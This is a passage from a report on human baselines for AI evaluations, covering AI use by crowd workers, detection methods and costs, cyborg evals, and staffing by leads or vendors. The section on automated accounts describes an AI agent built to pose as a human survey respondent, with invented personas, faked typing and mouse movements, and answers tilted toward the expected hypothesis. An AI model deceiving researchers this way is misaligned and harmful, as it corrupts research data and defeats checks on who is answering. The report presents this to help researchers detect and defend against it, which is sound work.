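The sample was small, and the task was tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the rate is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used AI. They then randomly assigned 720 people to different combinations of requests not to use AI and obstacles to using it. With no request or obstacle, an estimated 28% used AI. A direct request, combined with showing the text as an image or blocking copy and paste, cut this to 16%. But people who received the request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries.

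Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used an ordinary survey about drones and privacy instead. They collected 250 responses in July and August 2025, and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

| Platform and version of the survey | Respondents | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
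| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 84% |
| MTurk, copy and paste blocked | 51 | At least 27% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the differences within Prolific could be, since 8% is only four people and the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the answers given under the block were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

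*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions in one laboratory's studies showed evident AI involvement, which falls between the estimates for the two platforms. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rates vary so much by platform and task that a lead should measure them in each project rather than rely on a figure from elsewhere.

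None of these studies involved experts doing long paid tasks. The closest evidence is METR's 2025 trial, in which labellers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, or about 6%. METR also told its time-horizon baseliners not to use AI, but no equivalent figure seems to exist for them.

### Automated accounts

Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person, and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received an invented age, income, education and political party, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting itself. It could also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

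Westwood gave an AI agent 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Completing tasks too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, would have exposed it, and it declined 98% of these tasks. A survey cost about $0.05 to complete, so a fraudster would make about $1.45 from one that pays $1.50.

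The agent could usually guess what an experiment was testing, and its answers tended to support the hypothesis. That would be especially harmful in a persuasion study, where fake participants could report the change of opinion the researchers expect.

However, Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the model, skipping the slower step of filling in web pages. He also did not test whether the agent could join a panel and keep its account. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this is much harder than completing one survey, because good panels track each account's identity, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between the two tasks is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do once it has a survey link, but not how many agents are taking surveys.

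In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues tried to count the AI agents answering online surveys. They recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and ran an automatic check for AI agents, which flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged MTurk accounts were probably old-fashioned bots, because their answers were poor, while the AI chatbots that the researchers tried on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

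Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in Prolific's test of its own check, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could be over 2%, so a platform where the check flags 1% may have no agents. The five systems were four commercial products and an agent that Prolific built, so the test does not show whether the check would catch an agent designed by a determined fraudster. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine the check. Both objections are fair, but the study is the best available evidence that AI agents were rare on the better panels when the study ran.

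Gordon and his colleagues found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers. Panels that recruit and manage their own members did best. They charged more per person but cost the least per usable response. In a hypothetical example, a panel that charges $3 per response costs $3.33 per usable response if 90% are usable, while a marketplace that charges $2 costs $4 if only 50% are.

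Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, propose detecting bots through the limits of human reasoning instead of the weaknesses of AI. This may work for opinion surveys, but it is risky in a human baseline, because a rule that removes people for doing suspiciously well will remove some of the best performers and lower the human score.

### What the defences catch and cost

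The table gives rough extra costs for a baseline of 100 eight-hour attempts by 40 contributors at $100 an hour, or $80,000 in base pay. The estimates use assumed rates of $60 an hour for supervisors and reviewers and $100 an hour for expert interviewers.

| Defence | Extra cost | What contributors give up |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute identity call with each person | $1,600 | Name, face and payment details |
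| Live remote supervision, four people per supervisor | $12,000 | Working unobserved |
| Screen and keystroke logs, one session in five reviewed at four times normal speed | $2,400 | Anything that appears on screen |
| 20-minute interview after each attempt | $6,700 | Little privacy |
| In-person sessions, with $100 per attempt for travel and a desk | $22,000 | Choice of where to work |
| Paying for five attempts with admitted AI use, then replacing them | $4,000 | Nothing |

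**Identity checks** catch automated and duplicate accounts. They miss a real person with a chatbot open in another window, and Westwood notes that they cannot guarantee who finishes a survey after the check. A lead who uses a panel can ask its provider how often it rechecks identities, how many studies members may do in a day, and whether it looks for people who hide their location. For a survey of the public, recruiting by postal address is safer still because a fraudster cannot simply sign up, but it does not help to find machine-learning engineers. Epoch AI (2026) polled 2,021 US adults in March through a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address.

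**Supervised and recorded sessions** catch AI use on the contributor's screen. They miss a phone beside the keyboard unless a second camera shows the room, and many people will refuse to have a stranger watch them at home for eight hours. Recordings cost less than live supervision and let a reviewer return to a suspicious moment, but the reviewer can't stop a breach as it happens. Exam software that blocks other programs would be stricter, but it suits multiple-choice tests better than programming because engineers need their own tools.

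Keystroke and screen logs mainly detect pasted text. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. A single copy or paste is weak evidence, because 31% of respondents did at least one. Logs also miss people who photograph a question and retype the answer. Completion time is not a reliable sign of AI use either. Suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, but that difference could be due to chance.

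Even a good detection rule will flag innocent people when cheating is rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 contributors use AI, and a rule catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 40 people who used AI and about 48 who did not. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation with the contributor, not an automatic refusal to pay. Logging only the task window keeps passwords and private messages out of the data.

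In an **oral follow-up**, an interviewer can ask why the contributor chose one method over another, or have them make a small change to their solution on the spot. Contributors who pasted in code they don't understand will struggle, but those who used AI and studied the result may do well, and honest contributors who are nervous or speaking a second language may do badly. An oral follow-up costs more than a routine identity call because the interviewer should be able to judge the work itself. For surveys, TechRound reports a similar but cheaper method in which participants record spoken answers instead of typing them.

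**In-person work** is the strongest defence, since staff can supply the computers and collect phones at the door. It restricts recruitment to people who live nearby or will travel, so the baseline may represent only engineers in one city. People also behave differently when someone is watching. In a pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin found that some habits common among online participants, such as browsing other websites, did not appear.

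**Honest incentives** address the reasons people cheat. Under the METR pay scheme described earlier, a contributor who secretly used AI could earn an extra $1,200, the difference between failing the task and finishing it first. Smaller bonuses reduce the temptation, and so do clear instructions. TechRound reports that many survey participants who admitted using AI told researchers the instructions were confusing or too demanding.

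A lead can also promise to pay people even if they admit using AI, then analyse their attempts separately, but the promise alone does not make people honest. In the 2023 Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. None of the people flagged on Prolific in 2025 admitted it, although Xu and Malkin had told them their answer would not affect their pay.

Commercial AI agents were more honest than the human participants. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three agents to complete their survey under various conditions. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of the 30 with that request. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they disclosed that they were AI in nearly every case. Asking contributors not to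 use AI, and asking afterwards whether they did, therefore filters out some careless use of agents with almost no effort. These measures would not stop an agent like Westwood's, which is instructed to pose as a person.

An identity call, a recording of every session and interviews after a random fifth of attempts would add about $5,300 to the cost of expert baselines in this example, or 7% of base pay. The instructions also need to define AI use, since code editors and search engines now include AI features that a contributor might use without thinking of them as help.

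### The cyborg evals proposal

None of these defences restores a skill that an honest engineer has lost. *Cyborg evals*, a 2026 forum post, therefore proposes measuring "cyborgs", meaning people using AI. The main proposal compares people who use the current model with people who use the next one. A variation compares a model working alone with a person using it. The difference in their performance is the "cyborg gap", and a gap of zero means the person adds nothing.

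In the post's chess example, the best program and the best human were about equal in 1997. From 2005 to 2007, a person with a program could beat a program alone, although programs were already better than people. By 2017, adding a person no longer helped. Similar comparisons over time for software would show when engineers stop contributing. An unaided baseline cannot show this, because a model may be much faster than an unaided engineer and still produce better work with an engineer's help.

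Suitable tasks include copying an existing program, making code run faster, forecasting, and competing against another model. They need a wide range of possible scores, so that better models and people can still score higher. The follow-up post, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates a cost of about $10,000 for each new model, based on 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour. That is $200 per task, or two engineers at $100 an hour. At METR's rates, unaided baselines for 50 tasks of 32 hours would cost at least $640,000.

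The gap may be hard to measure in some fields. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from a basic method of combining human and AI judgements on 1,886 items. The people in that study were not working with the AI as an engineer does, but detecting a gap that small would take a very large study.

#### The claim that 8 hours has become 20

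*Cyborg evals* argues that unaided baselines no longer work, because a METR task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20. The post gives no experiment, participants or data for these numbers. Its evidence is METR's finding that many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which shows that they were reluctant but not that they had lost skill. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, but this compares work with and without AI today and doesn't show how long the same work would have taken in 2024.

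The claim is plausible in direction, since people get slower at things they stop practising. Its size is best read as an illustration rather than a figure for correcting a baseline.

Suppose it were right, and METR kept its old times for short tasks but timed new, longer tasks with today's engineers. A series of models whose horizon really grew from 1 hour to 8 would then appear to reach 20 hours. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 3, so the doubling time would look 31% shorter than it is.

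A slowdown that large would be cheap to detect. An organisation could take tasks that needed about three hours in 2024 and have similar engineers attempt them now without AI, in recorded sessions. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2, about nine successful attempts from each period would be enough to detect a 2.5-fold slowdown with 80% probability. Nine attempts of 7.5 hours each would cost $6,750 at $100 an hour, not counting failed attempts. Detecting a 25% slowdown would take about 150 attempts from each period. The engineers who agree to take part may be the ones who depend on AI least, so the test could understate the slowdown.

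### What the unaided baseline is for

An unaided baseline, which measures how people perform without AI, gives researchers a fixed point of comparison. The performance of people with AI changes with every model. The cyborg gap, which is the difference between a model's score with a person and its score alone, can therefore stay the same while both scores rise. Suppose a model scores 40 alone and 60 with a person, and its successor scores 70 and 90. The gap is 20 both times, although the new model alone beats the old model and a person together.

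Comparing each model with the previous one would show the improvement between them, but the errors accumulate over several generations. If each of five models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, the total gain is 3.7-fold. With an independent error of 10% in each comparison, the error in the total is about 22%. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, because each of the five increases could look tolerable even if the total would not. Researchers who want to measure AI's total effect still need people who work without it.

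There is also a good argument for letting contributors use AI. *Cyborg evals* points out that developers who don't use AI are hard to find and unlike the people who now do most of the work. For an employer deciding whether to buy a new model, the useful comparison is with staff who already use the current one. A study can also allow AI for only part of the work, as TasteVal did with its coding assistant. If researchers keep a copy of such an assistant, later contributors can work under the same conditions.

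### Reusing older baselines

Data collected before AI assistance became routine come from people who were still in practice at working without it, and reusing them avoids the cost of new collection. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes reusing METR's old human completion times. It expects this to work for models of 2026 and 2027 but probably not for later ones, because AI can already do many of the tasks alone and the tasks no longer resemble current work. In February 2026, METR described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. Old tasks may also have leaked into models' training data.

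Old baselines may not be free of AI either. According to *WeirdML time horizons*, the baseliners for METR's RE-Bench could use language models. Anyone reusing old data should first check whether the original instructions allowed AI use. For METR's long tasks, there is little data to reuse, because few of them have measured human times.

Old baselines can still help calibrate new ones. A lead can mix a few old tasks in with the new ones without telling contributors which are which. If today's engineers take 10 hours on tasks that took similar engineers 8 in 2024, the lead can divide the new times by 1.25 and publish both the original and adjusted times. This correction assumes that people have slowed down equally on old and new tasks, which may be wrong if they have lost more practice at some kinds of work than at others. With only a few attempts at the old tasks, the correction could also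 add more error than it removes.

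## Dedicated lead, research staff or outside company

An organisation that needs contributors can employ a human-data lead, leave the work to its researchers, or pay a data vendor. It can also combine these, for instance by having a vendor find 40 engineers for the lead to screen. Someone inside the organisation must always choose the reference population and decide which data to accept, because a vendor does not know what claim the study has to support.

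| | Dedicated lead | Research staff | Data vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Same standards in every study | Close to the research question, but standards vary between researchers | Depends on what the buyer can check |
| Speed | Slow first study, faster later ones | Slow when researchers are busy | Fastest for large samples |
| Cost | A salary, even between studies | Researchers' time | A fee on each hour, plus staff to manage the vendor |
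| Confidentiality | Few people see the tasks | Few people see the tasks | Another company holds tasks and personal data |
| Independence | Depends on the organisation's funders | Researchers may hope for a particular result | The vendor may also work for the developer under test |
| Contributors | One person to turn to | Support competes with research | The vendor usually handles pay and complaints |

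### How specialised the job is

OpenAI and Anthropic both use vendors for human data, but they still need staff to manage them and have advertised several kinds of specialist job. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* works with researchers, vendors and the people who train models, for $239,000 to $328,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's *Strategic Sourcing* vacancy was for someone to help buy human data. Anthropic's *Program Operations Manager, Human Data* job offered $270,000 to $290,000 for bringing in outside experts, such as pharmacists and securities lawyers, and checking Anthropic's records against its vendor's. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Human Data* (2026) manages vendors and sets quality standards, mainly for training data.

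Evaluation organisations spend much less on human data than companies like Google. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google had planned to pay one vendor, Scale AI, about $200 million in 2025. That is over 1,000 times the roughly $150,000 that METR spent on baselining for its time-horizon paper. At organisations with budgets like METR's, human data collection is often only part of someone's job.

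In 2024, Epoch AI wanted a project lead for a mathematics benchmark of about 1,000 questions, a role close to that of a dedicated lead. This person would mainly find outside contractors, manage them and review their questions. Another Epoch AI vacancy from around the same time, *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, combined mathematics with project management. The mathematician would set up quality checks and sometimes write questions, but would also recruit contributors and track the budget. This combination makes sense for mathematics, because a manager who cannot follow a proof cannot tell a hard question from a faulty one, but it is less useful if the next benchmark is about law.

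Epoch AI later advertised a more general job, *Special Projects Associate*. The associate would spend about half their time or more on new benchmarks, which included finding experts in many fields, checking that their contributions were good enough and organising symposiums. Other duties ranged from data licensing to answering the public's emails. The associate would report to the head of operations and work closely with the head of benchmarking. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Expression of Interest* still listed coordinating outside experts but did not specify how much time it would take, and the organisation was not actively prioritising filling the role. It may have filled the original post by then. Epoch AI gave the design of one new benchmark to a researcher, whose job, *Researcher, Evaluations*, covers choosing realistic office tasks, writing the rubrics and running the models.

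The UK AI Security Institute also relies on research staff. In an undated job advert from when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it sought a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* to design studies of people who use AI and build an analysis pipeline for large-scale human data. Applicants needed experience collecting behavioural data online, for example through Prolific, and an understanding of research ethics and data protection. The scientist would guide the colleagues who built the study software and follow progress through their reports.

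The AI Security Institute's more recent vacancies divide the work in a similar way. The *Research Assistant*, with an application deadline of 1 June 2026, would help design and run large randomised trials of how AI influences people. The *Research Engineer*, advertised the same month, might build a study in which several people and AI systems talk and play a game together. This arrangement suits online experiments, because a participant panel handles most of the recruitment and researchers rarely need to know participants individually. The assistant's contract lasts only six months, which keeps costs down between studies, but the institute may lose what the assistant learns about confusing instructions or unreliable participants when they leave.

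METR's arrangements are harder to reconstruct. An old jobs page listed its Human Data Lead under operations and the engineer for its human-data pipeline under research. In June 2026, its job feed had no human-data vacancy (METR, 2026), and its general research post was mainly for running and improving evaluations. A later version of that post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, includes project management and contact with AI companies but does not mention recruiting contributors.

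METR's *Task Development Engineer*, a remote contract job advertised around August 2026, involves writing difficult tasks, checking that existing ones are solvable, and baselining and scoring tasks in the engineer's own field. One skilled person can therefore do several kinds of work that METR would otherwise have to recruit for separately. But engineers should not baseline tasks they wrote or checked, because someone who already knows the solution will finish far too quickly.

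These advertisements do not show that METR has stopped using a human-data lead. It may have filled the job and taken down the advertisement, or it may have divided the duties among its researchers.

### What a dedicated lead adds

A lead is most useful when experts are scarce. Suppose an organisation knows of 30 suitable virologists, and three of its research teams each contact all of them in the same year. Each virologist gets three unconnected requests, perhaps with different rates of pay, and some will stop replying. A lead can combine the requests, remember who prefers short tasks, and avoid giving someone a question they have seen in another study.

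Reusing a group of contributors also saves money on screening. The two-stage screening described earlier cost about $520 for each person accepted, so a group of 20 costs $10,400. If four studies share one group rather than recruiting their own, the organisation saves $31,200, which would cover only an eighth of a $250,000 salary. The time saved may be worth more, particularly for grading. An organisation can collect a human baseline months in advance, but it can't grade a new model's answers until it has the model. A lead with 20 graders who already know the rubric can start grading the day the model arrives.

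Long projects give a lead more to do. The laboratory biology trial ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, and somebody had to deal with missed sessions, safety training and changes to the rules throughout. A researcher can handle this alongside other work for a week, but over two months either the participants or the research will probably suffer.

A single person in charge of quality can also keep studies consistent with one another. If three researchers run separate baselines, one may allow AI-powered search, another may ban it and the third may not mention it. Their results will then not be comparable, even if each study is sound. And unless the researchers share records, one may hire a contributor whom another has dropped for secretly using AI.

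The main argument against hiring a dedicated lead is that demand comes in bursts. An organisation may need hundreds of hours of baselines before it releases a new test suite, then very few hours for months afterwards. If a lead on $250,000 a year has only four months of useful human-data work in that year, each of those months costs $62,500. The lead can do other operations work in between, as Epoch AI's associate would, but this makes the job less attractive to specialists.

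A lead may also not know the research question well enough to see why a task is going wrong. If half the baseliners abandon a task, a lead may assume the problem is recruitment and look for more persistent people, while the researcher who wrote the task might notice that its instructions contradict each other. Researchers can miss problems too, because after weeks of working on a task they often cannot see what is confusing about it. The lead and a researcher would catch many of these problems by watching the first few recordings together.

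The lead's targets can bias the data. If an organisation judges its lead by the share of attempts that succeed, the easiest way to raise that share is to recruit stronger people. This also lowers the cost per usable attempt, but the baseline no longer describes ordinary professionals. The researchers should therefore set the reference population and the rules for excluding attempts before collection begins, and the lead should need their agreement to change either.

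If researchers handle everything, the person who decides whether to exclude a strange result may already know which conclusion it supports, and this can bias the decision. A lead who doesn't know how the model scored can decide more fairly.

### How much work a lead has to save

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a lead costs $250,000 a year and an hour of a contributor's time costs $150. The lead covers the cost of the post by preventing the loss of

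*$250,000 / $150 ≈ 1,670 contributor hours a year*

Lost hours are those that produce no usable data because of a preventable mistake, such as a broken task, unclear instructions or AI use that invalidates an attempt. Hours spent on an attempt that fails because the task was too hard for the contributor are not lost, since the failure is part of the result.

An organisation that buys 2,000 hours a year would have to be losing more than four-fifths of them for the lead to pay off in this way. At 10,000 hours, the lead has to save one hour in six. The baselines in METR's time-horizon paper took 2,529 hours in all, so a lead would have had to save two-thirds of them.

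The answer also depends on the salary. The table applies the same $150 an hour to salaries from real job postings. However, the jobs differ, and those at AI companies are mostly or partly about training data.

| Post | Annual salary | Hours to save |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, special projects | $75,000–100,000 | 500–670 |
| Epoch AI, expression of interest | $95,000–153,000 | 630–1,020 |
| OpenAI, human-data campaigns | $239,000–328,000 | 1,590–2,190 |
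| Anthropic, programme operations | $270,000–290,000 | 1,800–1,930 |

Epoch AI's general operations post would pay for itself with less than half the savings needed to pay for the $250,000 lead. But an associate paid $75,000 may not be able to tell whether an engineer's solution is good, so a researcher would still have to check it.

A lead also frees researchers to do research. METR's research vacancy in June 2026 had a salary range of about $286,000 to $503,000, so $400,000 is a reasonable round figure for one researcher. At that salary, every three months of a researcher's time that the lead frees is worth $100,000.

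| Researcher time freed | Value | Contributor hours still to save |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,670 |
| A quarter of a year | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Half a year | $200,000 | 330 |
| Five-eighths of a year | $250,000 | 0 |

Recruiting, answering contributors' questions and chasing payments could easily take up half a researcher's time during a large study. A lead on a lower salary can do most of this work as well or better, which is probably the strongest financial argument for hiring one. The argument fails if researchers spend only a few weeks a year on these tasks.

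The savings are easy to overestimate, as the METR project priced earlier shows. If half of all attempts fail, its 50 long tasks take 6,400 hours and cost $960,000, an average of $150 an hour. But under METR's pay scheme, someone who fails at a task that others complete earns only the base rate of $100. Preventing a failed attempt therefore saves $100 an hour, and the lead has to prevent 2,500 hours of failure rather than the 1,670 that the average suggests. The failure rate would have to fall from 50% to about 18%. On hard tasks, a lead could hardly do that without choosing exceptional people.

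For such a project, the lead's value lies more in protecting the whole data set. The organisation might have to discard a $960,000 baseline, perhaps because nobody can tell which contributors used AI. A lead who reduces that risk by 26 percentage points is worth $250,000. A risk that large seems unlikely in a carefully planned study but quite possible in one that nobody has time to supervise. The calculation also leaves out the harm from an undetected error in the baseline, which is hard to express in dollars.

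A lead's cost can also be compared with a vendor's fee. If a vendor adds 30% to contributors' pay of $150 an hour, its fee is $45 an hour, or $90,000 for 2,000 hours. The fee reaches $250,000, the cost of a lead, at about 5,560 hours. Below that number of hours, a vendor is cheaper if its data are equally good and the customer spends little time checking them. Vendors rarely publish their margins, so an organisation has to ask for a quotation to make this comparison with real numbers.

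### What a vendor can do better

A vendor's main advantage is the number of people it can reach. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Even if only one in 10,000 could do a particular task, that would be 500 people, far more than most evaluation organisations could find through referrals. Many of them may be busy or no longer interested, but a vendor can probably still find 30 tax accountants faster than a lead who doesn't know any.

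Vendors also handle uneven demand well, because when one customer needs nobody for three months, another customer's project can keep the same contributors busy. They also manage contracts and payments in many countries, which can take a small non-profit weeks to set up for a single contributor.

A vendor's large pool helps less when the study needs very specific people. Even a vendor with millions of programmers might have had none of the 16 developers in METR's 2025 productivity trial.

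### When a vendor also works for the developer

A vendor can develop a conflict of interest during a contract. In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplied data to most of the large AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters' sources said that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, Elon Musk's xAI also wanted to leave, and Microsoft was pulling back. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and they feared that Meta would learn their plans.

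Scale replied that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Meta took a minority stake without voting rights, and quotes Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, promising customers that Scale would continue to work with them. OpenAI also left, but Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports a spokesperson saying that OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The deal therefore sped up departures that were partly under way, and none of these reports shows that Meta obtained another customer's data. Some of the loudest calls for neutral vendors came from Scale's competitors, who stood to gain its business.

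Evaluation organisations have a different worry from Google's. A vendor that supplies training data to a developer may have the same experts write the questions that test the developer's model. An expert who writes a good chemistry question for a test in March may write a very similar one for training in May, without meaning any harm. Suppose a model would score 40% on a private test of 100 questions, and close copies of ten typical questions enter its training data. If it then gets all ten right instead of four, its score rises to 46%, a gain large enough to look like progress between two versions of a model.

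Mercor regards the overlap between its customers as a strength. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI developers and other businesses draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that what Mercor learns from one group helps it serve the other. He does not suggest that Mercor passes one customer's questions to another. The overlap may also produce better tests, since experts who have seen how models fail can write harder questions. But a vendor that earns most of its money from AI developers has little reason to upset them. The number of possible conflicts is also growing, as The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to win Chinese developers as customers too.

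Keeping the work in-house does not guarantee independence either. Epoch AI managed FrontierMath's authors itself, but OpenAI funded the work. Readers need to know who funded a test and who could see it, however it was staffed.

### The 2026 breach at Mercor

A vendor holds copies of the tasks and of contributors' personal data. In March 2026, hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI services. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that this gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded personal information about Mercor's experts.

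Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer questions about these claims, and in its notice to experts it confirmed only the theft of personal information.

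Customers had to find out whether their projects were affected. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Developers can change a research plan after a leak, but an evaluation organisation might have to stop using a test altogether because its answer key is no longer secret. Replacing the questions may take months of expert work.

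The experts waited longer for details. Mercor emailed them about the incident in early April, but its notice identifying which of their data was stolen is dated 25 June, almost three months after the intrusion ended. Mercor attributed the delay to a careful review of the stolen files and offered two years of free credit monitoring.

Some contributors sued Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven class actions by 23 April, which alleged that the breach had exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of people's computers. The plaintiffs also allege that, in its ordinary business, Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims and says that it complies with all relevant laws.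 As allegations in lawsuits, these claims are much weaker evidence than the company's own account of the theft.

Mercor still attracted investors after the breach. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Investors were judging the company's prospects, so an evaluation organisation still has to ask about its security.

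An in-house team could have suffered the same attack, because evaluation organisations also use free software libraries to connect to AI models. A small non-profit may well have weaker defences than a large vendor, but it can hold less data. The identity checks and screen recordings that expose AI use also create files that a thief would want. If an organisation makes its recordings evenly over a year and deletes each one after 30 days, an intruder on a given day will find about 8% of the year's recordings.

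### What to settle before using a vendor

An organisation can reduce many of these risks in the contract. It can keep the answer key and final scoring in-house, so that neither the vendor nor its contributors hold the complete test. It can also ask which contributors have recently worked for the developers under test and exclude them. Excluding them is practical for common skills, but might rule out most available specialists in a small field. The contract should also require the vendor to report a change of ownership, and let the organisation leave if a developer buys a stake.

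Pay needs the same attention. A customer that pays the vendor $150 an hour may not realise that the contributor receives only $70, and may wonder why experts it believes are well paid make so little effort. The contract can set a minimum rate for contributors, limit the length of unpaid screening tasks, and let contributors report faulty tasks directly to the researchers. Direct contact also improves the data, because a contributor who has to go through two account managers to report a missing file will often guess instead.

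The vendor must also supply the details about contributors that *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for. It may regard its recruitment methods as a trade secret or may not have recorded them, so the customer should check before paying for 3,000 hours of work. The customer should also ask whether the vendor removes weaker contributors during a project. In a human baseline, this has the same effect as raising the pass mark of a screening task halfway through the study, though most of a vendor's customers would welcome it.

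A small trial will show whether the vendor can do all this. The organisation could buy 20 attempts at tasks it already has baselines for, mix in one task with a deliberate fault, and interview a few contributors afterwards. The attempts would cost $15,600 at four hours each and $195 an hour, including the vendor's fee. If nobody reports the fault, either the contributors are not reading the instructions carefully or their questions are not reaching the researchers.
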